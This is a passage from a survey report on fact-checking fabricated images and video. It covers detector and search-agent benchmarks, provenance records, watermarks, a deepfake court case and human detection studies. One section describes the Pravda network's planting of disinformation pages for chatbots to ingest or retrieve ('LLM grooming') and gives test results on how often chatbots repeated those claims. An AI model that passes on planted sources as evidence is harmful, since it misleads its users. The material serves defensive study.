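A more serious doubt is that the general models may have been trained on these fakes. Many of the 600 came from fact-checking sites, including 131 from Lead Stories, 49 from Snopes and 43 from AFP. A model trained on those pages could have learned the verdicts along with the pictures. Kimi may have inferred from news about the fires that the Hollywood picture was false, or it may have drawn on a memorized fact-check of that picture.

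Yu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure may have affected the results. One could measure the effect by comparing each model's results on fakes that appeared before and after its training data ended. The benchmark suits this comparison because the team keeps adding new cases.

A model trained on reports that the sign survived can help someone who sees the picture a year later. But people most need a verdict in the first hours, before anyone has written about the event. A model without web access has no information about the event at that point, so its advantage over a visual detector should be smallest then.

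### Edited photographs

Both approaches did badly on small edits to real photographs. Yu and colleagues tested systems on 20 edited images and their originals. A system passed a pair if it accepted the original and flagged the edit. Most systems accepted both versions in 17 of the 20 pairs.

Tossing a coin for each image would pass five of the 20 pairs on average, and 20 of the 24 systems passed five or fewer. Gemini passed eight, the most of any system, and GPT passed one.

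One pair shows a storefront in China. According to Dazhong News, somebody removed two parked vehicles from the picture and submitted the edited version as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. No system got this pair right. Empty pavement is plausible, and most of the pixels still come from a camera. To learn whether vehicles had been parked there that day, a checker would need the original picture or a witness.

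Other edits were just as effective. Adding luxury clothes and logos to a photograph of Australian ministers fooled 22 of the 24 systems. When AI was used to sharpen faces in low-resolution footage, 23 systems accepted the invented details. The same kind of change made Alex Pretti's phone look like a gun to some viewers. A reverse image search could find the ministers' press photograph, but not the original of a private inspection photo if it exists only on somebody's phone.

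### Combining the two approaches

Visual detectors and general models make different mistakes, so using both might improve detection. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that all ten visual detectors missed, and B-Free caught 79 of the 240 that Gemini missed.

The simplest way to combine visual detectors with general models hardly helps. Yu and colleagues paired every detector with every model and flagged an image if either system did. Compared with the general model alone, the median pair caught 9.4 percentage points more fakes but wrongly flagged 9.0 points more photographs. Balanced accuracy improved in only 35 of the 80 pairs. An editor would do better to treat a disagreement between the two systems as a reason to investigate.

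On 96 of the 600 fakes, at least three quarters of the systems in each of the three groups answered "real".

### One false fact in a real picture

Of these benchmarks, *WorldFact-Bench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge most directly. It contains 1,274 pairs of images. For each pair, the researchers took a real image from a traceable source and chose a visible fact they could confirm, such as the order of letters on a keyboard. They edited only that detail, for example by changing Q-W-E-R to Q-W-F-R. The new detail had to be false, so they rejected any edit that could match another valid version of the same object. AI models and human reviewers then checked that the rest of the picture had no obvious damage.

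A system receives one image at a time, with no caption, no hint about which detail to check and no access to the other version. It passes the pair only if it labels the original real and the edited version fake, so a system that always gives the same answer scores zero.

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score, passing 32.2% of the 1,000 test pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing on each image. Guessing would also get 25% of pairs exactly backwards, while Gemini did so on only 1.4%. Gemini usually missed the edit and called both versions real. The table separates these outcomes and adds the balanced accuracy they imply.

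| System | Both right | Both called real | Both called fake | Backwards | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32.2% | 62.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 65% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12.9% | 76.3% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 53% |
| Kimi K2.6 with web search | 26.9% | 71.6% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.1% | 78.2% | 10.5% | 3.3% | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with web search | 14.8% | 61.9% | 9.9% | 13.4% | 51% |
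| Qwen3-VL-8B as an agent | 18.5% | 43.3% | 30.4% | 7.8% | 55% |
| PROBE (best visual detector) | 14.2% | 72.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% | 52% |

Web search clearly helped Kimi, which passed twice as many pairs and got far fewer backwards. Search mostly made the small model Qwen3-VL-8B label more images as fake, including genuine ones. Chen and colleagues say search helped this model too, because its score rose from 8.1% to 14.8%. That is too generous, since the share of pairs it got backwards rose even more and its balanced accuracy fell slightly.

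The researchers then organized the search with an agent, a program that lets a model take many steps. The agent keeps a table of the details it might check. For each one, it records what the picture shows, what it found in a source, and whether the two agree. It does not treat missing evidence as a contradiction. With the same small model, the agent passed 18.5% of pairs, and removing the table cut this to 11.9%.

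Chen and colleagues also gave the agent parts of the answer to find out where it was failing. Telling it which object to check raised its score from 18.5% to 23.7%, and telling it which detail to check raised it to 31.9%. Supplying the right evidence raised it to 50.0%. With all three, it still failed on a quarter of the pairs.

The remaining failures show that an agent must read an image correctly as well as find relevant facts. In one picture, the researchers changed a number on a pressure gauge from 3000 to 3500. The agent correctly decided to check the sequence of numbers, which a person could do by reading the dial carefully, without a search. But it misread the dial and accepted both versions.

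These scores probably understate what a person with a search engine could do. The researchers turned off reverse image search because it could have returned the original and revealed the answer, but a professional fact-checker would usually start with that search. They also did not test Gemini with web search, and they ran the agent only on small models.

### How a searching agent investigates

In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent to answer the broader question of whether the situation in a picture is real, regardless of how the picture was made. An AI-generated picture of a true event counts as true, and a genuine photograph with a false date written on it counts as false.

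The agent gets a picture, an instruction to verify it and up to 24 actions. Before each action, it writes a short note with what it has established, one question that is still open, and what it will do next. It can then:

- inspect the scene, zoom in on part of it or read its text
- search the web or run a reverse image search
- open a page
- compare the picture with another image

For one test picture of a museum, the agent has to determine whether the scene is an opening or a stage of construction. In a possible investigation, the agent reads the museum's name from a sign and searches for whether it has opened. It finds news articles with pictures of the same building, which confirm that the museum exists and could lead a careless checker to accept the picture. The agent opens an article, finds that it describes building work, and compares the article's photograph with the test picture.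 It then searches for whether the museum had opened by the date of the picture, writes a verdict and cites the pages it used.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,527 pictures, 377 true and 1,150 false. They blocked fact-checking sites so the agent could not look up a ready-made verdict. They also measured how often a response gave both the right verdict and enough evidence to establish it.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, picture only | Balanced accuracy, with investigation | Right with enough evidence, picture only | Right with enough evidence, with investigation |
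|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.7% | 71.7% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7% | 72.3% | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | – | 79.1% | – | 52.3% |

Searching raised the share of verdicts with enough evidence much more than it raised accuracy. GPT-5.5 gained only about 2 points of balanced accuracy, but the share of pictures it judged correctly for a reason it could support rose from 3.7% to 50.5%. A user can open a cited page but can do little with a verdict that comes without evidence and is right about three times in four.

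The contrast is partly a result of the measure, since a model that cannot search has few ways to present evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash also judged whether the evidence was enough, although it was one of the models tested and had helped train the best Qwen agent. When GPT-5.5 searched, about a third of its correct verdicts still lacked enough support.

Wang and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on 4,872 investigations by a much larger one, then on corrections to its own mistakes. Before training, it rejected 93% of false pictures but accepted only 51% of true ones. Afterwards, it rejected 78% of false pictures and accepted 80% of true ones. It had apparently learned not to reject pictures just because it couldn't confirm them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same fault, but worse. Even with search, it accepted only 30% of true pictures, so a journalist relying on it would discard most of the genuine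 ones.

The researchers also removed the trained agent's tools one group at a time. The share of pictures it judged correctly with enough evidence fell from 52.3% to 35.9% without web search, to 40.0% without image search, and to 46.0% when it could neither open pages nor compare images. Balanced accuracy fell by less than 5 points in each case.

### Results across generators

An external fact check should not depend much on which generator made a picture. Three recent generators made most of the pictures in the test, both true and false. A perfect artifact detector would therefore flag all of these pictures and have a balanced accuracy of 50% on them. The table shows the balanced accuracy of the small Qwen model.

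| Generator | Picture only | Agent before training | Agent after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 62.5% | 69.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT Image 2 | 53.0% | 66.4% | 78.8% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 49.4% | 60.2% | 69.7% |

The model was close to chance on two of the three generators when it judged from the picture alone. Searching and training each helped on all three, although the training pictures included none from GPT Image 2 or Seedream. These results were more consistent than those from retraining video detectors on DF26.

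The scores still differ by 9 points after training, perhaps because the generators rendered details with different clarity or because some sets of pictures contained harder facts. The trained agent gave enough evidence least often on pictures from Nano Banana Pro, the generator it had trained on (47.0%, against 58.4% for GPT Image 2). Familiarity with a generator therefore seems to matter little once the agent can search.

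### Matching pictures to news articles

A reverse image search works only if the search engine has a copy of the picture. In one collection of 624 images from fact-checking articles, it returned no usable pages for 172, or 28%. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) tried using news articles about the same place or event in such cases.

One method guesses a picture's date and place by searching a collection of 88,859 articles from the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. Because headlines often describe a scene badly, a language model wrote captions for photographs that might plausibly accompany each article. A version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, finds the articles that fit the picture best. Other programs then reorder these articles by place and by event, and the method takes its guesses from the dates and places of the top articles.

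On *New York Times* photographs, the system's first guess was exactly right for 30.0% of places but only 3.2% of dates. The top three articles were more useful as evidence for a multimodal model, raising a 100-point score for closeness in time and place by an average of 9.7 points across five models. On the images without usable search results, the best combination beat an earlier system that relied on reverse image search by more than 8 points.

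The articles can also mislead a model. In a sample of 50 pictures, they led Qwen2.5-VL to correct five wrong locations but abandon six right ones. The overall score rose, which suggests that the articles help on balance, but a model that relies on them too much can do worse on pictures it got right without them.

The choice of newspapers also matters. The system itself scored 38.7 on the fact-checking images, many of which come from India and East Africa, compared with 54.1 on *New York Times* photographs. Adding local newspapers would probably help more than adding more articles from the same two papers, because using only a third of the articles lowered the score by just 1.2 points.

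A checker can compare a picture's date and place with its caption, which is most useful when the picture is a real photograph from another year or country. A date and a place don't establish that the picture is genuine.

### No trace, or the wrong event

Search agents often find nothing. Wang and colleagues tell their agent that an empty search does not prove a picture false, but that repeated empty searches for an event should make it reconsider whether the event happened. As with missing footage, doubting the event makes sense for an explosion in a capital city but not for a family dinner.

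The agents in both benchmarks must also choose between two verdicts. Chen and colleagues' agent answers "real" when it finds no contradiction, even if it has not finished checking. It stopped with an important detail unresolved on 17.2% of images, and a user who saw only the label would not know. "Not enough evidence" would be a better answer for these images, although automated claim checkers handle that verdict worst.

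Evidence about the wrong event is harder to notice, because the agent has a real page to cite. Chen and colleagues followed their agent's searches stage by stage. The agent searched for the right thing on 76.7% of images, found a source with the deciding fact on 54.0%, and ended up with evidence that matched the object, version and period on only 34.1%. In one case, it wrongly rejected a genuine picture of a Kodak Brownie camera because it had applied information about related models to the one pictured.

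The opposite error can occur with news pictures. A search to verify a fabricated picture of a protest in Paris will find articles about real protests there. An agent that accepts these as confirmation has checked the city and the type of event, but not whether the pictured protest happened.

New images of private scenes are the hardest to fact-check. Suppose an anonymous account posts a generated picture of a mayor accepting an envelope in a restaurant. A search would confirm that the restaurant exists and that the mayor eats there, but not that the mayor took an envelope. To check that, a fact-checker would need the mayor's diary, footage from the restaurant's cameras or a witness.

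The benchmarks don't measure how often agents fail on images about which nobody could establish the truth, because they leave those images out. Yu and colleagues exclude images whose origin they can't document, Chen and colleagues start from facts with traceable evidence, and Wang and colleagues reject cases that their reviewers can't resolve. These exclusions are hard to avoid because a benchmark needs reliable labels.

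### Evidence planted for AI to find

A forger can also supply the missing evidence. The main documented example concerns text and comes from a group of websites called the Pravda network. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed aimed at chatbots more than human readers. People have called this tactic "LLM grooming". Planted pages might enter a model's training data, or a chatbot might find them when it searches the web.

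In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from a Russian fake news network with 150 domains and about 3.6 million published articles. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found a much smaller effect. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Britain and from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claims, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Only 34 answers (8%) cited the Pravda network, mostly to question the claim, and four of them used it as support.

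They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full question list or scoring rules, for using obscure questions meant to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as if they had repeated it. The last criticism doesn't fit well with the figures in The Decoder, which list debunked claims separately, but nobody can settle this without the scoring rules.

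Obscure questions can't explain the whole difference either, because ten of the 13 questions in the smaller study were also narrow, and five came from NewsGuard's own report. The two studies tested different sets of chatbots, and companies may have responded to the publicity in the weeks between the tests. The 5% is also a rough estimate because it comes from 13 questions asked on one day. The safest conclusion is that the risk depends heavily on the chatbot and the question.

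The cause is also disputed. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so that a search returns whatever exists. The citations of Pravda sites came almost entirely from narrow questions that closely matched those sites' stories, as would be expected if data voids were the cause. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that some falsehoods appear in search results after many fringe sites repeat them, and that others are there because somebody is trying to corrupt AI systems.

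For fabricated images, the two explanations are largely the same. An event that never happened is a data void by definition, since no reliable outlet covers it until someone debunks it. A forger who invents a bridge collapse in a small town may need only five websites, with far fewer than 3.6 million articles, to supply everything an agent can find about it.

Citing sources protects a user only if the agent or the user considers who published them. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda sites but did not support the claim, only one explicitly identified a site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

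The image benchmarks barely test this threat. Wang and colleagues made most of their false pictures themselves, so no website had repeated the claims in them. Their trained agent had a balanced accuracy of 77.2% on pictures from the web and 76.8% on the constructed ones. That is mildly reassuring, because misleading copies of the false web pictures may have been online. But only 145 of the test pictures were false ones from the web, and a misleading copy that somebody shared in passing is much less of an obstacle than a set of pages written to deceive the agent.

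## Field tests of provenance records and watermarks

When nobody can establish whether an event happened, a checker can still try to find out where the file came from. Signed records and invisible watermarks show this more directly than a search for earlier copies, because the camera or generator adds them when it makes the file. Both methods mostly work on a new file, but problems usually start when people share it.

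### How a signed record works

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and the Associated Press. The public name for the records is Content Credentials. In the worked example that C2PA gives, someone takes a photograph with a camera that supports the standard:

1. The camera writes statements about the picture, called assertions. They include information about the camera and a thumbnail of the image.
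2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if any byte of the data changes, and adds it to the assertions.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret cryptographic key.
4. It stores the assertions, claim and signature inside the image file as a bundle called a manifest.

An editing program or AI tool can add its own manifest later, so the file can accumulate a history.

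In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, the Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe how viewing software checks a provenance record. The software looks for a manifest, confirms that the signer holds a valid certificate from a trusted list, and compares the hash in the manifest with a new hash of the file. If a forger changes one pixel, the two hashes no longer match. Correcting the hash in the manifest breaks the signature, and the forger needs a trusted certificate to sign it again.

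Valid Content Credentials show who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. They don't show that the signer's statements are true or that nobody staged the scene, so the staged photographs of the Cottingley fairies could have had valid credentials.

### How an invisible watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. In a system such as Google's SynthID, an encoder changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, and a decoder later checks for the pattern those changes form. The pattern can therefore survive a screenshot or a platform's compression, either of which destroys or invalidates a manifest.

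Users of Google's *SynthID Detector* upload a file, and the tool scans it and shows which parts probably contain the watermark. The result can be unclear. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* warns that a very simple picture may not have enough detail to hold a watermark, and that a small edit may not leave a detectable one.

Detecting a SynthID watermark shows that a participating tool made or altered at least part of the item. Those tools now include OpenAI's as well as Google's, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union. Detection doesn't show what the tool changed or whether the change matters, as with the picture of the kneeling American pilot.

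### What platforms do with the record

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's generator Sora, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and viewers had to open the video's description to find the note, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

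The test used only one video, but platforms process uploads automatically, so a second Sora video would probably have lost its provenance record too. The test does not show how often platforms label AI content, since a platform can read a record, add a label and then discard the record.

For an audit published in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, uploaded 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

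The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

Incompatible formats explain many of the failures. According to *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) by IPTC, the standards body for news metadata, Google and OpenAI put their notice in a C2PA manifest, while Meta AI puts it in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn read the manifests but missed Meta's notice, and Instagram seemed to do the reverse. Pinterest read both formats but couldn't interpret Google's more complex version of C2PA. LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored about 67%, the score expected of a platform that recognizes two of the three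 companies' notices.

Some videos lose their provenance records before they are uploaded. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick check in which Sora's download button kept the Content Credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without them. Someone could therefore remove the records without meaning to.

### Why a missing record proves nothing

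If a platform removes every provenance record, real and fabricated items will both lack one, so a missing record doesn't help a checker tell them apart (its likelihood ratio is 1).

A missing label could in principle be mild evidence that an item is genuine. Suppose 15% of the pictures someone sees are AI-generated, all the AI-generated ones come from the three companies in Indicator's second audit, and platforms never label real photographs. A missing label would then lower the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 15% to 13% on Instagram and to about 5.5% on LinkedIn. The assumption about the three companies is the weakest of these. The Washington Post notes that even Sora had a version for software developers that added neither the visible watermark nor Content Credentials.

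A missing provenance record is an unreliable sign of fabrication, because most people's cameras don't sign their photographs. Young and colleagues worry that viewers will come to distrust unsigned pictures as signed ones become more common. They say this could do harm when footage shows human rights abuses, since the witness may have had only an ordinary phone.

### Watermark checkers in 2026

AI companies released public checkers for their own watermarks in 2026. In July, Reuters tested Meta's on 40 pictures from the generator Muse Image. The checker verified all 40 originals but failed to verify 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta had advertised that the watermark survives cropping. It told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal. This is still a serious weakness, because people crop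 pictures every day.

SynthID has similar limits. EBU Spotlight's staff photographed a screen showing a Google-generated image, and the checker did not recognize it. They also warn that heavy compression or filtering can hide the watermark.

A checker can also fail because of the software around it. Google lets people check files by asking its chatbot Gemini. Schenk (2026), in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, found that when someone checked several files in one chat, Gemini appeared to repeat the first file's result for the others, producing both false alarms and misses. Starting a new chat for each file was a sensible precaution.

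The widest test so far, reported in Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, covered 13 companies with large AI products. Seven had no dedicated public checker in August 2026. Of the other six, only one had a checker that recognized all the test images from the company's own generator.

Each company's checker detects only that company's marks, so even if every checker worked perfectly, a reader with a suspicious image would have to try one website after another. A negative result from Meta's checker, for example, does not rule out that Midjourney made the image.

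### Wrongly signed files

Missing provenance records are common, and mostly harmless if people understand what their absence means. False records are rarer but more dangerous, because checkers have good reason to trust them.

In September 2025, a photographer named Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign a picture of a pug flying an airplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes the method. Horshack generated the image with AI, converted it into Nikon's raw photo format, and used a second camera without C2PA to help disguise it as a normal exposure. He then used the Z6 III's multiple exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, to get the camera to accept the image and sign the result. The signature was valid even though the image was an exact digital copy of the AI original.

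Nikon paused the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The revocation affected honest photographers too. A viewer's list of trusted signers also has to be current, since software with an old list might still accept the pug image.

Signing is easier to misuse on computers than on cameras or phones. Young and colleagues point out that the owner of an ordinary PC can modify any program on it, including the one that signs files, and can use the signing key without extracting it. C2PA has begun to assign security levels to certificates, but a level helps only if viewers can see it and know what it means.

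A forger can also mislead people with an accurate record. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone makes a trivial change to a genuine photograph with an AI tool and publishes the result. The tool correctly records that it edited the picture. If viewing software shows only "made or edited with AI", people may conclude that the whole photograph is fake. Showing the original thumbnail and marking the edited area would prevent this, which is a strong argument for displaying the history instead of a single label.

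Watermark detectors can also falsely detect watermarks in unmarked images. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested openly available systems. The error-correcting detectors in one family, TrustMark, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version.

Checkers can solve most of this problem by comparing the detected message with the one they expect. If a message has 20 random bits, an unmarked image will match all of them by chance about once in a million tries. But the checker must know which message to expect, which is possible when someone claims that a particular company made an image and harder when the question is whether the image has any mark at all. The researchers did not test SynthID, so the results don't apply to it.

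### Comparing and combining the methods

Young and colleagues compare signed records and watermarks with a third method, fingerprinting. Software computes a code, called a fingerprint, from a picture's general appearance, so that near copies get similar codes. The checker looks up the code in a database of known items. The table gives some of the report's ratings.

| | Signed record | Watermark | Fingerprint |
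|---|---|---|---|
| Has a digital signature | Yes | No | No |
| Resists forgery | Yes | No | Yes |
| Survives removal by platforms | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Survives deliberate removal | No | No | Not applicable |
| Supports a high-confidence result | Yes | No | No |

Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has an interest in the first column, but the ratings fit the field tests well. Signed records gave exact results until a platform removed them, while watermarks lasted longer but gave less certain results.

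The report recommends linking watermarks to manifests. Each watermark holds an identification number, which a database uses to find a stored copy of the manifest. The researchers worked through 60 combinations of results that the three methods could give for one file. Only 20 supported high confidence, and in all of them either the file still had a valid manifest or its watermark led to a stored manifest with a matching hash.

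When a platform compresses a picture, its bytes change, so the hash no longer matches, even if nobody has altered anything a viewer would notice. The report advises companies to show the public only high-confidence results, so someone who downloads a compressed picture from a social network and checks it would usually get no result. Platforms can avoid this by checking the record at upload, before compression, and showing users what they find.

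Fingerprints work on items that never had a mark, but a large database makes accidental matches more likely. Kazempourradi and colleagues set the rate of false matches at one in ten million comparisons, so a search of a million pictures still produces a false match about one time in ten. The best fingerprint method recognized 75.5% of altered copies, and the best one licensed for commercial use recognized 65.0%.

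On one shared set of altered images, watermarks and fingerprints together identified 69% of the copies. The two also interfere with each other. After watermarking, 62.0% of images no longer matched their originals under ISCC, the only open fingerprint on C2PA's list. It seems a company using both should compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

### Legal duties as of December 2026

Under Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, providers of generative AI systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act doesn't prescribe a technology or a minimum detection rate.

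The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Content circulating before August doesn't need a mark, according to the law firm Cobalt (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to demonstrate compliance.

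California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August, after an amendment (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*) delayed it from January. It applies to generative systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the main requirements for images, video and audio are that companies add a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one, and provide a free public tool that detects their content. The seven companies without a public checker in August therefore appeared to be breaking the law.

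Both of these duties fall on the companies that make generators, so they do not address the failure the Washington Post found. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to look for standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible and let users inspect it. Camera makers must offer a provenance option on new devices from 2028.

Young and colleagues criticize some of the details. California law calls for disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, but novices can easily remove visible marks, and skilled attackers can remove the best invisible ones. The platform rules could also lead companies to display old, unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit, alongside signed records, making a false date look official.

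### Do better generators weaken provenance checks?

Better generators don't weaken provenance and watermark checks the way they weaken artifact detection. For watermarks, this follows from the theory of detection limits, and a signature is equally valid however realistic the picture is. Indicator's two audits support this. Four of the five platforms labeled a larger share of AI content in March 2026 than in the previous October, although that winter's new generators were fooling many visual detectors. The platforms had got better at reading the records, which doesn't depend on how realistic the content is.

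The main weakness is that not all generators participate. According to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026), Google announced last spring that its tools had made more than 100 billion AI images and videos. Marking that much content can help with casual misuse, such as a joke picture that loses its original caption, but it won't catch a forger who chooses a generator that doesn't mark its output.

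Progress in AI indirectly weakens watermarks. An image generator can add noise to a marked picture and rebuild it, and Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that this removes watermarks hidden in the pixels. A better generator should do this with less visible damage. Some chatbots can recognize their own company's pictures without the visible watermark, as NewsGuard found in five tests of Gemini, but this offers little protection against a determined forger.

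AI editing of genuine photographs is probably a bigger problem in the long run. Suppose half of fabricated pictures have a readable AI mark, and so do 2% of genuine ones because someone used AI to tidy the background. The mark then has a likelihood ratio of 25, and if 15% of pictures are fabricated, a marked picture has an 82% chance of being one of them. If AI touch-ups become so common that 25% of genuine pictures carry the mark, the ratio falls to 2 and the chance to 26%. The watermark would still work perfectly, but it would be only weak evidence of fabrication. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic material, so a record of what changed, and where, will matter more than the mark.

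### Fabricated witnesses in court

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the judge had to assess recordings without any signed record of their origin. The plaintiffs, who represented themselves, asked the court in March 2025 to rule for them without a trial, and their evidence included videos that appeared to show witnesses. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that someone had used generative AI to make or alter nine of the exhibits.

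The first signs of a problem were visible and audible flaws in two of the videos. The person in them spoke in a monotone, chose odd words, didn't pause where a speaker normally would, and seemed "generally robotic", according to the ruling quoted in Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. The mouth also didn't match the words. EDRM, an organization for lawyers who work with electronic evidence, quotes Kolakowski's comparison of these videos with a third. All three purported to show a witness named Geri Haas, but the third seemed to be a real interaction, while the two suspect ones showed no facial expressions and appeared to loop.

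The file's metadata played a supporting part, and Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* mentions it after the robotic speech and the mouth movements. Ordinary metadata may give the date of a recording and the phone that supposedly made it, but it is unsigned. If the claimed phone could not have produced the file, that is strong evidence against the person offering it, but consistent metadata may have been typed in by a careful forger. A signed record from a secure phone would be much harder to fake, although the Nikon pug shows that a court should still ask how the device creates its signatures.

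At a hearing in June, plaintiff Maridol Mendones gave Kolakowski evidence that a detector would not have had. She said that some of the witnesses in the exhibits had died or that she could not contact them, which reinforced the judge's suspicion. The court ordered the plaintiffs to explain why it should not end the case, then dismissed it permanently on 9 September 2025. TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that Kolakowski refused in November to reconsider.

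The flaws mattered mainly because they prompted the other questions. A better generator would probably have given Haas normal expressions and matching lips, and the judge might then have had no reason to look further. But the other checks would still have been available. A court can require a party to produce the witness, the phone or the original file, and an honest plaintiff can usually produce at least one. People who receive the same video in a group chat can ask the sender for these things but can't insist.

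## Experiments on people judging without AI help

Most people who receive a suspicious video can do little more than look, listen and search. In experiments, people who only look and listen do slightly better than chance on the best fakes, and searching often leaves people more convinced by a false story.

### How well people do

In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), Diel, Lalgi and colleagues pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%). Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, and the confidence interval for each included 50%.

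Diel and colleagues conclude that people are not significantly better than chance, but this does not show that people are guessing. Their audio average draws on only eight results, and its interval runs from 38% to 83%, so it rules out very little. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* They put average accuracy at 56.1% and conclude that people do beat chance. The two papers' averages are nearly the same, so they differ in precision rather than in how well they found people perform.

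Neither average would help someone judge a single picture. At 56% accuracy, if people misjudge real and fabricated pictures equally often, a verdict of "fake" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If 15% of the pictures a person sees are fabricated, that verdict raises the chance that the picture is fabricated from 15% to 18%.

Averages also mix easy fakes with hard ones. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 listeners caught 73% of artificial voices. According to *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, people reached 78% on phone videos of everyday activities, while AI detectors fell to 54%. The volunteers who watched the DF26 and RA-Bench clips did well on clips from some generators but no better than chance on those from at least one.

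### Pictures of damaged goods

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested the kind of picture people submit in small legal disputes, such as photos of dented cars, spoiled food, cracked screens and receipts. They collected 200 genuine photographs and had GPT-4o describe each one. Six image generators each made a picture from every description, which gave 1,200 fakes.

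The 136 participants had no forensic training. Each judged ten genuine and ten synthetic pictures, knowing that some might be AI-generated. They could answer "unsure" but could not zoom in. Four multimodal models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) judged all 1,400 pictures.

People recognized 65.4% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 35.8% of the genuine pictures, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. The models recognized an average of 44.1% of the fakes and never flagged a genuine picture, for a balanced accuracy of 72%. The table shows the results for each generator, with the balanced accuracy they imply.

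| Generator | Fakes caught, people | Fakes caught, models | Balanced accuracy, people | Balanced accuracy, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 79% | 99% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 74% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 63% | 70% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 58% | 57% |
| Flux 2 Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 58% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 56% | 53% |

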